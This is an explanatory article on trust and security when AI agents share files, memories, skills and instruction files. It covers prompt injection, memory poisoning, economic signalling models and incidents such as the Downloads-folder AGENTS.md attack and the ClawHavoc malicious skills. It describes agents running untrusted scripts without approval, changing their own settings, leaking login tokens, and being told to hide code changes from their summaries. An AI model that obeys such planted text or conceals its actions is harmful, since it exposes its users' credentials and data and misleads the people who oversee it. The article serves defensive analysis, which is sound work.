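# Sharing files and memories between AI agents: trust, manipulation and security

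## What does one agent hand over when it shares a file or a memory?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for someone by using tools to read files, run code, search the web or send messages. Agents often work alongside other agents and share documents, notes, instruction files and stored memories with them. These can save the recipient from repeating another agent's work, but they can also carry malware, instructions from someone the recipient does not work for, or false claims that the recipient keeps and later passes on. Computer security has dealt with untrusted files for decades, but some of its standard remedies do not suit the way language models handle text.

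### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one use to the next. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes it as a stateless engine that maps a prompt to a response, and an agent as the same engine placed in a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It supplies the tools, loads files, enforces permissions and assembles the context, which is the text the model is given to produce its next output. Text outside the context can affect that output only through what the model learned in training.

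Anything an agent needs to remember after a session ends has to be stored outside the model, in what developers call persistent memory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people host themselves, is a convenient example because its memory consists of ordinary text files that anyone can open. Its developers say the model remembers only what it saves to disk. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes OpenClaw's files as a light scaffold that gives a model identity, memory and abilities without hard-coding any of them.

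OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page lists a small set of files. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions. SOUL.md sets persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md records the user's preferences. MEMORY.md keeps long-term facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day holds running notes. The harness copies AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and USER.md into the context at the start of every session, so the agent never has to decide to read them. MEMORY.md should load only in private sessions with the owner, not group chats. Today's and yesterday's notes load when the user starts afresh. The agent has to find older notes with a search tool, which matches meaning as well as exact words. The agent writes much of this material itself, when the user asks it to remember something, as it works, and in a silent extra turn just before the harness condenses a long conversation.

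Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, are files that a harness loads as standing guidance. At the start of each conversation, the harness for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a CLAUDE.md file written by people and an "auto memory" of notes written by Claude. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads its own SOUL.md, which goes into the prompt word for word after scanning and truncation, according to Nous Research's *Context Files*. Because agents share so many file names and formats, an instruction file written for one agent will often work in another, whether or not the file is hostile.

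An artifact is a document, spreadsheet, piece of code or other file that one agent writes and another may read. A skill is a package that an agent installs to gain an ability. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* page describes a skill as instructions and metadata, with optional resources such as scripts and templates.

An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave lists three: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. Everyone and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including other companies' agents, search results, shared documents and tool output. Claude should treat any instructions from these sources as information, and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a comparable scheme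 called the Chain of Command, which gives each instruction an authority level and uses those levels to settle conflicts between sources.

### Six channels

One agent can pass data to another in at least six ways. They differ in who can write the content, when the recipient reads it, and how much weight the recipient gives it.

| Channel | Who can write it | When the recipient reads it | Authority |
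|---|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Any agent with a route to the recipient | On arrival | That of a principal if the sender directs the recipient's work; otherwise information |
| Ordinary document | Anyone who can create or edit the file | When a task leads the agent to open it | Information |
| Shared memory store | Every agent or person with write access | When a search returns the entry, or at start-up if the harness preloads it | Often the same as the recipient's own notes |
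| Instruction file | Anyone who can edit the workspace or project, often including the agent | At the start of every session | Standing guidance, close to a principal's instruction |
| Installed skill | Its author, and anyone who can alter its folder | Name and description early on; full text when a task seems to match | Guidance for those tasks; its scripts run with the agent's access |
| Exported memory | The agent that kept the notes, and anyone who edits the export | After import, usually through search | Often the same as the recipient's own notes |

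The authority of a direct message depends on which agent sends it. When one Claude model assigns work to several others, Anthropic wants each of them to treat its messages as coming from an operator or user. Their replies count only as conversational input, so the first model should treat any instructions in them as information rather than orders.

Agents give instruction files great weight, and in many projects many people can write them. A project's CLAUDE.md is shared with the code through version control, so a contributor whose change is accepted can alter what every colleague's agent reads at start-up. The file can also import other files. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a project's file imports something from outside the working directory. Anthropic describes this step as protection against files that other people commit to a shared project.

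Skills are a less obvious way for an outsider to influence an agent. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* page, the harness starts a run by showing the model only a list of available skills, with their descriptions and file paths. The model opens the full instructions when it needs them. If two skills have the same name, the copy in the agent's workspace takes precedence over the one that came with the software. A folder received from another agent could therefore override a skill that the owner already trusted, even with the original still on the disk. Agent Skills, the open standard for skills, warns that a freshly downloaded project can silently put instructions into an agent's context, and suggests that a harness load a project's skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

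Sharing or exporting memories can make it unclear who wrote them. An OpenClaw owner can let other trusted accounts on the same machine read and edit MEMORY.md, and the model receives their entries in the same file as the agent's own. The developers are more careful with imports. OpenClaw can import the memories that a user has built up with Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Claude Code or Hermes, but it puts them in a separate folder that the agent can search and doesn't merge them into MEMORY.md.

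This kind of authority is the weight that developers want the model to give a text. Permissions are separate and are controlled by the harness. Anthropic describes both CLAUDE.md and auto memory as "context, not enforced configuration", whereas the Claude Code program enforces its settings whatever the model decides. OpenClaw likewise calls the safety guidance in its prompt advisory and points owners to tool policies, approvals and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code) for hard limits. So a stored note that the user has approved all payments does not change the payment settings, though it may affect whether the model stops to ask.

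### Why a stranger's text can work as a command

Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. When a website looked up a customer's name in a database, somebody could type a command in SQL, the database's language, into the name field, and the database might run it. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers now send the command and the name separately, so the database engine treats the name only as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far, and at that level it doesn't distinguish between data and instructions. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model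 to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

This is called prompt injection, where text the agent reads gets it to follow instructions its principals did not give. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing, because in both a third party uses misleading content to get something done that the victim never asked for.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model receives its system instructions, the user's messages, retrieved pages and its own reasoning as a single stream of tokens. Developers put tags in the stream to show which role each stretch of text belongs to, and the model should treat text with the tool tag as information, never as instructions. But the researchers argue that models identify the speaker largely from other cues, such as style and word choice, so text that sounds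 like the user can gain the user's authority despite its tag. If they are right, a model could mistake another agent's notes for its own, because both may have the same tone, headings and even file names.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. A model turns every token, whether it belongs to instructions or data, into a list of numbers called an embedding, in one shared space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such a model if nothing enforces a separation between control and data. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed or how much damage a misled model can do when its harness restricts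 it. David C concludes that designers should regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider may talk it into misusing, and should plan for the risk that remains.

### One file, followed for a week

Suppose agent A has moved an online shop's records to a new server. Agent B, which works for another firm, is about to do a similar job, and A offers it a file called "notes from my last project". Most of the file is sound advice, but it also contains a script that installs some tools, an instruction to send a copy of every status report to an outside address, and a remark that the nightly backup probably covers the archive tables too. That remark was true of A's server but is false of B's.

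On Monday B opens the file. The harness puts the text into B's context, labeled as tool output, and at this point the text has only the authority of an ordinary document.

B then writes a summary. Summarising can easily drop a word like "probably", and B's version reads "nightly backup covers archive tables". Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, give this as one way a memory can lose its integrity without an intruder. A summariser authorised to edit the record turns a tentative claim into an apparent fact.

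Next, B saves the line in its notes for the day. The line is now in B's own file and in B's own words, and nothing connects it to A unless someone has recorded its provenance (where a piece of data came from and who has changed it). A harness may have a safeguard at this stage. OpenClaw, for example, runs a background process called dreaming, which promotes the more useful notes into MEMORY.md and keeps out candidates from untrusted sources. But such a filter relies on the source label, so if the harness has recorded the line as B's own observation, the filter won't exclude it as untrusted.

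The following Monday, B's user asks it to free some disk space. The old note no longer loads automatically, so B searches its memory for anything about backups, finds the line, and deletes the archive tables, which have no other copy. Neither session looks alarming on its own. In the first, B read a colleague's remark about backups, and in the second it consulted its own notes and did what its user had asked. Lin and colleagues describe the same gap in deliberate attacks, where the attacker has finished planting the memory before the harmful action begins, so a check limited to one session cannot cover both.

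A's file could have hurt B in three different ways, and each calls for its own protection.

If B runs the script, the computer carries out its commands with whatever access B has, regardless of how well the model understood the file. That access can be wide. OpenClaw warns that an agent's workspace is only its default folder, and that the agent's tools can reach other parts of the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing.

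The sentence about status reports is a prompt injection, an instruction that does harm only if B obeys it. If B copies the sentence into its memory, B could obey it whenever the harness or a search brings it back into the context. If the sentence were in an instruction file, B would see it at the start of every session. A harness that blocks messages to unknown addresses would still prevent the leak, even if the model were fully deceived.

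B believes the false remark about the backup, in the limited sense that its later outputs treat the remark as true. Neither a malware scanner nor a filter for suspicious commands would catch the remark, because it contains no code or commands. Permissions would not have helped either, since B was allowed to delete tables and its user had asked for space. A could have made the remark without lying. Deliberately planting false or hostile content in an agent's persistent memory is called memory poisoning, and researchers have measured how often it works. If B now gives its notes to agent C, C receives the claim with B as its apparent source.

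The harms can also combine. A false statement that the firm has already vetted the script makes B more likely to run it, and an instruction to save the file's contents preserves that statement. OpenClaw advises agents writing notes that will affect later actions to record when the note applies, when it expires and, if it matters for trust, who the source is. If B had recorded that the information came from A and concerned A's own server, B would have had a reason to check the backup before deleting anything.

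## Why would an agent offer its memories, and why would another take them?

Agent B took agent A's notes on moving the shop's records because they seemed likely to save it work. A may have been trying to help, as a colleague would, but B could not tell from the offer alone, since an agent that meant to harm B would have offered much the same file and wording.

### What each side stands to gain

An agent's motives, in this setting, are whatever its principals want from it, together with any tendencies that training has left in the model.

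The most obvious honest reason to share memories is to save work. If one agent spent three days finding out which tools fail on large tables, another can read the answer in seconds. Files also let an agent continue its work after a context reset, which happens when a session ends or the harness condenses a long conversation. A colleague on the same job may have kept better notes than the agent did. Agents can also pool what they know. Ten agents repairing different parts of one program will each find faults the others haven't seen. Some working agents have left notes for one another on shared message boards.

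The sender can also benefit without deceiving anyone. A coordinating agent that gives its notes to a helper gets the job done sooner. A company that sells a database wants other firms' agents to use it correctly, so it has a reason to publish good notes. The sender loses little by sharing because it keeps its own copy, though it may reveal its owner's confidential information.

A dishonest sender, agent A, may want access to files, passwords or money that the receiver, agent B, can use and A cannot. A can get that access by having B run a script or follow an instruction. A may instead want to influence B's decisions. For example, a note claiming that one supplier's software is unreliable could steer B's purchases for months. A may also want to recruit B to work towards A's goals or pass the file to more agents. One success can then lead to others, because agent C may trust B even if it would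 never have trusted A.

A sincere sender can also be compromised. Suppose someone planted a false note in A's memory last month, and A's records no longer show where it came from. A now offers the note to B in good faith. A would pass any test of its motives, so B cannot assume the file is sound just because A means well.

### What an offer tells the recipient

Economists have long studied what one party can infer from the words or actions of a better-informed party. Several of their models apply to shared files but make assumptions that may not hold for software that people can copy and rename.

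In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when the receiver cannot verify the message and sending it does not itself affect either side's payoff. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, the sender divides the possible truths into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth.

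For example, suppose A knows how reliable its script is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and B wants to rely on it to exactly that degree. A's owner sells the script, so A wants B's reliance to be 0.1 higher than the script's reliability. If B believed exact figures, A would inflate them, so B cannot believe them. A can credibly tell B only whether the reliability is above or below 0.3. B then sets its reliance at the middle of that interval, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the true value is 0.3, A would like B to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both, so A has nothing to gain by moving the dividing line. If A wanted B's reliance to be too high by 0.25 or more, B could learn nothing from A's messages.

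Agents can write a confident, detailed recommendation in seconds, which fits the model's assumption that sending a message takes no effort. But Crawford and Sobel also assumed that the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from its own. That is reasonable when both agents work for the same owner, and Crawford and Sobel showed that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. When an agent leaves notes for its own next session, the writer and reader have nearly the same interests. If A is a stranger, B may not know who A's principals are or what they want. A's promise that the file is safe then gives B no reason to trust it, because an honest sender and a hostile one would both make that promise.

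An action that takes money or effort can be more convincing than a promise. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, whatever their education. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stop short of the threshold if 2 − y* is below 1, and the more productive ones reach it if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly. This works only because education costs the more productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

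That condition fails for most of what makes a file look trustworthy. An attacker can use the same model as an honest sender, so thorough documentation and a tidy change history cost the attacker no more. The attacker can also pay for one convincing file and offer copies to a thousand recipients. Spence distinguished signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they cannot. A software agent has few indices, since its operator can change its name, its stated history and the model it claims to run on.

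A deposit that the sender forfeits if the file proves harmful would come closer to meeting Spence's condition, because a hostile sender expects to lose it more often. The deposit would have to exceed what the attacker hopes to gain. It also wouldn't deter a sincere sender that doesn't know its memory is poisoned, because that sender would expect to get its money back. Spence's applicants enter the market too rarely to build reputations. An agent that takes a new name after each failure similarly lacks a reputation, unless something like a digital signature ties it to its record.

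B can do better with claims it can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another family of models, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, and the buyer can count them after the sale. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who makes no promise gets the price of an empty box, so every seller does best to state the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. When the buyer treats silence as bad news, the salesman discloses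 everything that matters to the purchase.

If A offers a script without its test results, or a memory without its source, B can apply the same scepticism and assume the worst that fits what A has disclosed. But many memories cannot be checked the way apples can. B cannot go back and watch A's server on the night of the move, so A can lie about what happened.

The result also requires a buyer who can detect withholding. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is very hard for an agent to prove about its own memory. If A's notes contain no warning about the archive tables, B cannot tell whether A saw no problem or deleted the line. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. A model's context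 is limited too. If A chooses which twenty of its thousand entries B reads, all twenty could be true and still mislead B.

Grossman's sellers can back their claims with a warranty, such as a diamond seller's promise to take back a stone that weighs less than stated. This works even if the buyer and seller never deal with each other again, as long as someone can enforce the warranty. An agent that has disappeared or changed its name cannot honour one, so an identifiable person or firm would have to guarantee the warranty.

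Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that trade can collapse when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Suppose used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Since 3p/4 is less than p, nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof counted this loss of honest trade among the costs of dishonesty.

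Bad files can crowd out good ones, though for a different reason than in Akerlof's car market. His sellers must give up their cars, so owners of good cars leave when the price is too low. A gives away only a copy, so B's low opinion of the file is no reason to withhold it. The greater danger is that hostile senders can multiply by taking new names. If two of a hundred senders are hostile and each uses 49 names, half of all offers will be hostile. Recipients may then refuse everything, and honest agents will have no reason to spend time preparing files for others.

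Akerlof also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. When buyers and sellers have the same information about each car, trade can go on at a price that reflects average quality. A sincere sender with a poisoned memory knows no more about the poisoning than the recipient does, so it has no reason to hold the file back, and such files can spread freely among well-meaning agents.

### When more evidence makes a decision worse

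It may seem that B has nothing to lose by reading the file first and then deciding how much to believe. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that this is true of an ideal reasoner, one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and always picks the act with the highest expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility through the cases in which an observation gives result k. A reasoner that acts at once must choose a single act for all results, while one that looks first can choose the best act for each result. Good's theorem follows from the inequality

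Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of acting at once. Looking first cannot be worse, because the reasoner can still pick the same act whatever it sees. Looking is better if some result would change its choice.

Suppose B is 90% sure that the nightly backup covers the archive tables. Deleting the tables is worth 1 if the backup covers them and −20 if it does not, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Without more evidence, deletion has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so B leaves the tables alone. If B can inspect the backup settings with no effort, it expects to delete the tables safely in 90% of cases and leave them alone in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9.

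The theorem also covers unreliable evidence. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* applies it to a gambler who is offered a free racing tip. The tip may be wrong, but the gambler can discount it according to how often they think the tipster is right. An ideal reasoner could read a liar's notes just as safely. It would learn from A's line about the backup only that A had written the line. If it thought A would have written the line whether or not it was true, it would remain 90% sure and leave the tables alone.

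Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* makes explicit the assumptions behind Good's proof. One is that making the observation doesn't change the facts that matter. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The reasoner must also know that it will update its beliefs correctly afterwards and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines two people who don't meet this condition, so Good's theorem gives them no reason to look at the evidence. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a "mindworm" in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act available.

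When a language model reads a file, the file itself can act as the mindworm, because its text enters the same context as the agent's instructions and reasoning. A prompt injection can change B's goals without changing its beliefs, which puts B in the position of the compulsive loser. A false memory can do damage even if B's goals stay the same. If B takes A's line about the backup at face value, it becomes certain that the tables are safe to delete. By B's own earlier estimate, deleting them is worth −1.1, and B would have got 0 by not reading the line. Ahmed and Salow note that earlier work traced failures of the theorem to taking signals at face value and to forgetfulness, among other flaws. An agent that saves a claim but loses its source has both problems.

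More generally, let U be the utility function by which B's principals would judge the outcome. Suppose that after reading the file, B chooses as if it were maximising another function, V. The value of reading is then the expected U of the acts that V favours, which may be far lower than the value of acting without reading. An attacker who can choose V can lower this value as far as B's permissions allow. B also cannot rely on noticing the change afterwards, because the file may have altered the judgement B would need to notice it. It is therefore safest for B, or whoever configures its harness, to decide how to handle a file before the model reads it.

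### Accept, check, contain or refuse

We can compare B's options using some illustrative numbers. Suppose that 2% of the files B receives are hostile. B gains 1 point by accepting a good file, loses 100 by accepting a hostile one, and gets 0 by refusing.

| Policy | Expected gain from good files | Expected loss from hostile files | Expected value per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every file | 0.98 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | −1.02 |
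| Use a check that catches 80% of hostile files and rejects 10% of good ones | 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 | 0.02 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.4 | +0.482 |
| Use the same check after attackers adapt and it catches only 30% | 0.882 | 0.02 × 0.7 × 100 = 1.4 | −0.518 |
| Accept every file, with containment that cuts the loss to 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | +0.78 |

Let p be the chance that a file is hostile, g the value of a good file and L the loss from a hostile one. Let d be the share of hostile files that the check catches and f the share of good files that it wrongly rejects. Taking the files that pass the check is better than refusing them all when

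(1 − p)(1 − f)g > p(1 − d)L

If the check uses resources, their value is subtracted from the left side. With no check, d and f are both zero and the rule becomes p < g/(g + L). When g is 1 and L is 100, B should accept unchecked files only if fewer than 1 in 101 are hostile. Containment that cuts the loss to 10 raises the limit to 1 in 11.

The check in the table has to catch about 56% of hostile files to break even. An attacker who can get hold of the check can keep rewriting a file until it passes, so a catch rate measured on old attacks may be too high. Containment limits what B can do after reading the file, for example by running scripts in a sandbox or keeping passwords out of reach. It doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but it can make good files less useful. A migration script, for example, can't work without access to the server. Even if containment halved the value of good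 files, the expected value would still be 0.49 − 0.2 = +0.29.

Adding a check to containment does not always help. A check that catches 80% of attacks raises the value with containment from 0.78 to 0.842. The weakened check lowers it from 0.78 to 0.742, because rejecting a tenth of the good files loses more value than stopping a few extra attacks gains.

Sincere but compromised senders can be enough to make accepting unchecked files do more harm than good. Suppose 0.5% of senders are malicious and 1.5% of the others unknowingly pass on a poisoned file, which together make roughly the 2% in the example. Even if B could turn away every malicious sender, accepting the remaining files unchecked would still be worth 0.985 − 1.5 = −0.515.

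B may also leave harm to others out of its calculation. If 40 of the 100 units of loss fall on B's owner and 60 on agents and people further along, then accepting every file is worth an average of 0.98 − 0.8 = +0.18 per file to the owner, even though it is worth −1.02 overall. The risk also grows with the number of files. If B accepts 50 and each independently has a 2% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 64%. The average value per file is therefore a poor guide when one bad file could ruin the owner.

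The value of a good file, g, is only what it adds to what B could find out without it. B could have inspected the backup settings itself before deleting the archive tables, so A's remark about the backup was worth almost nothing to B.

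## Can a file from another agent carry malware?

It can, if something on the recipient's computer runs code that the file contains or points to. Agent A's notes on moving the shop's records came with a script that installs tools, and B might run it just because the notes recommend it. A file can also start a program in several other ways, some of which work before the language model reads any of it.

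### From a received file to running code

A skill's setup script is the most direct way to deliver malware. Many skills need extra software, so an installation step looks normal to agents and their owners. An attacker can also leave the setup script clean and hide a malicious command in the code that does the skill's advertised job.

A file may instead recommend a package from a public library such as npm, which hosts JavaScript code. The file then contains only the package's name, which may later lead to different code. In 2026 researchers at Pandex tested this with llms.txt files, which companies put on their websites to guide AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, they checked 6,214 domains and found 120 whose files pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. They registered some of the names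 and put up test packages that would contact them after installation. The first contact came within four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Schneier (2026) explains in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that the packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, including Claude, Codex and Hermes.

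The results depended heavily on the model. Tom's Hardware reports that when the researchers asked for a project based on a vendor's documentation, GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the test code at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. The vendors had created the risk unintentionally, through outdated documentation or a typo. An agent that passes on old setup notes in good faith could expose a recipient in the same way.

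Settings files can start code without any decision by the model, because they tell the harness which helper programs to launch and which commands to run at certain moments. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings run commands and steal credentials when a user opened an untrusted folder. Codex had a similar flaw, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, according to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*. The Claude Code flaws are fixed too, as ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports, but a user can still approve hostile settings. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* explains that Anthropic treats the answer "Yes, I trust this folder" as consent to the project's full configuration. The trust prompt protects a user who inspects the folder before answering. Adversa AI also built a version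 of its attack for automated build systems that requires no click.

Criminals have used settings files too. In June 2026, an attacker spreading a worm called Miasma added a supposed dependency update to several GitHub repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found that the update contained no dependencies, only a 4.3 MB program and the settings to start it automatically. According to Vaughan (2026), the program stole credentials as soon as a developer opened the repository in a coding agent.

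Some file formats are designed so that loading a file can run code. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to share trained machine-learning models, stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. A step can call a function, including one that runs a system command. Loading a hostile pickle file may therefore run the attacker's code before anyone has used the model. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, restrict by default what such a file can call. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. If A offered B a trained fraud detector instead of notes, B would need to know which format it was in.

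A flaw in the program that opens a file can have the same effect. Git, the tool most programmers use for version control, keeps its settings for a project in a hidden folder. In September 2026 Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven coding agents that let those settings name a command for the agent to run, outside its sandbox and without approval. Four had no fix at the time. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) notes that an ordinary Git download does not include the hostile settings, but a shared archive, drive or USB stick does. An agent that sends a colleague a whole project as an archive therefore passes on any hostile settings that a Git download would have left out.

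### Text that an agent carries out

Operating systems prompt the user before running a program from the internet, but not before opening plain text, because text does nothing by itself. An agent with command-line access can do what the text describes, so a text file given to it can cause harm.

In July 2026, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrated that files can carry malware, using a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map locations. The researchers added a disguised malicious program and a script that launched it. They also added a short note to the README, the file that introduces a project, recommending the script as a security check. They asked Claude Code and Codex to test the security of the folder. Both agents inspected the script, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. Both were working in modes that leave most approvals to an automatic classifier.

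The README presented a tool that seemed useful for the job, as an honest colleague's notes would, and contained no orders for the agents. AI Now Institute contrasts this with a Java testing tool whose maintainer had added an explicit instruction for agents to delete tests and code, which Claude Code caught.

A file's text can cause harm without mentioning a program. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 26 malicious skills for OpenClaw that add guidance to the agent's context at start-up. One example describes the folders that hold a project's version history as disposable clutter. When the user later asks for more disk space, the agent deletes them. The abstract reports success rates from 16.0% to 64.2% across six models and 52 ordinary requests, but the introduction gives 78 requests and rates of up to 89%. Existing scanners missed 94% of the skills, and computer scientists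 have proved that no scanner can be complete. The researchers assumed that no strict sandbox separated the agent from the user's files, so the success rates describe an agent with few outside limits.

Malicious code can also write instructions for an agent to follow. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test package that detected when it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of a compromised package, which can already run code. That is a fair point about the first infection, but deleting the package would not delete the instruction file, so anyone cleaning up has to look for both.

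### The file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, the security firm Forever Security published its analysis of an instruction file it had found on a customer's computer, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The firm's software had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The agent was working in the Downloads folder, and an AGENTS.md file there contained the instruction to install the package. Nobody knew how the file had got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a website delivered it, because browsers can save files to that folder without a click. The case shows that hostile instruction files exist outside laboratories, but there is no sign that another agent sent this one.

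Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes how the researchers then tested the attack. They opened Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it an unrelated task. Before starting the task, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package, and it ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also run the attacker's command. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

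The file's length and dull tone seem to have mattered. Codex refuses a short request to install the package, but this file was 13 KB long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers wrote a different attack for it. In a CLAUDE.md file, they asked the agent to save a settings change, which they presented as a company's internal gateway. The change sends Claude Code's requests and the user's login token to the attacker's server. Claude Code complied about half the time. The researchers could then use a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. Their server could also pose as the model and send back commands, usually from the next session onwards. In about a fifth of tests, they got code to run in the same session.

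These rates don't show which product is safer, because the two attacks used different texts and had different aims. They also apply only once the file is in place and somebody has opened an agent beside it. Codex ignores instruction files in folders it doesn't yet trust, so the attack on it works only if the user has used Downloads as a working folder before. The tests did not measure how often websites plant such files, how many people have one, or whether either agent would obey the same text if another agent sent it as an ordinary document.

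According to Forever Security's customer data, reported in Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, about half of the firm's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. People who hire a firm to watch their agents may use them more heavily than most. Starting an agent in Downloads also does no harm unless a hostile file is there.

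The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as intended. That may be true of the model, but a harness could still ask the user before loading an instruction file that a browser had saved, as operating systems do with downloaded programs.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace where OpenClaw agents and their owners get skills. In early February 2026 the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on offer. An OpenClaw agent called Alex narrates Koi (2026), but its owner, the researcher Oren Yomtov, checked every finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of those on offer. Of these, 335 appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

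The skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarisers and similar tools. Their professional-looking documentation listed malware among the prerequisites. On Macs, the malware was Atomic macOS Stealer, which takes passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it out for $500 to $1,000 a month. Windows users got a password-protected archive, because antivirus software can't scan the contents of one. Among the other six skills, two hid a command in working code, so that normal use of the skill gave the attacker control of the machine. A supposed weather tool sent the agent's configuration file, including its keys, to an outside address.

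Many of the victims may have been people rather than agents. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company, says the attackers used fake prerequisites to persuade users to download files and paste commands themselves, and avoided triggering the downloads through OpenClaw. Koi's narrator suggests that agents would comply just as readily, but Koi reports no test of this. The ClawHavoc campaign is strong evidence that shared skills can carry malware, but weaker evidence that agents fall for it.

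Antiy CERT gives a much higher count of 1,184 malicious packages, but this includes all those that had appeared on the marketplace up to 5 February, even ones ClawHub had since removed. Koi counted only the malicious skills on the marketplace at the time of its audit. Antiy CERT traced the packages to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of them. It does not explain whether it counted new versions of a skill separately. Koi's figure of 341 out of 2,857 is the better estimate of the chance that a skill picked at random in early February was malicious, while 1,184 gives a better idea of how much the attackers uploaded.

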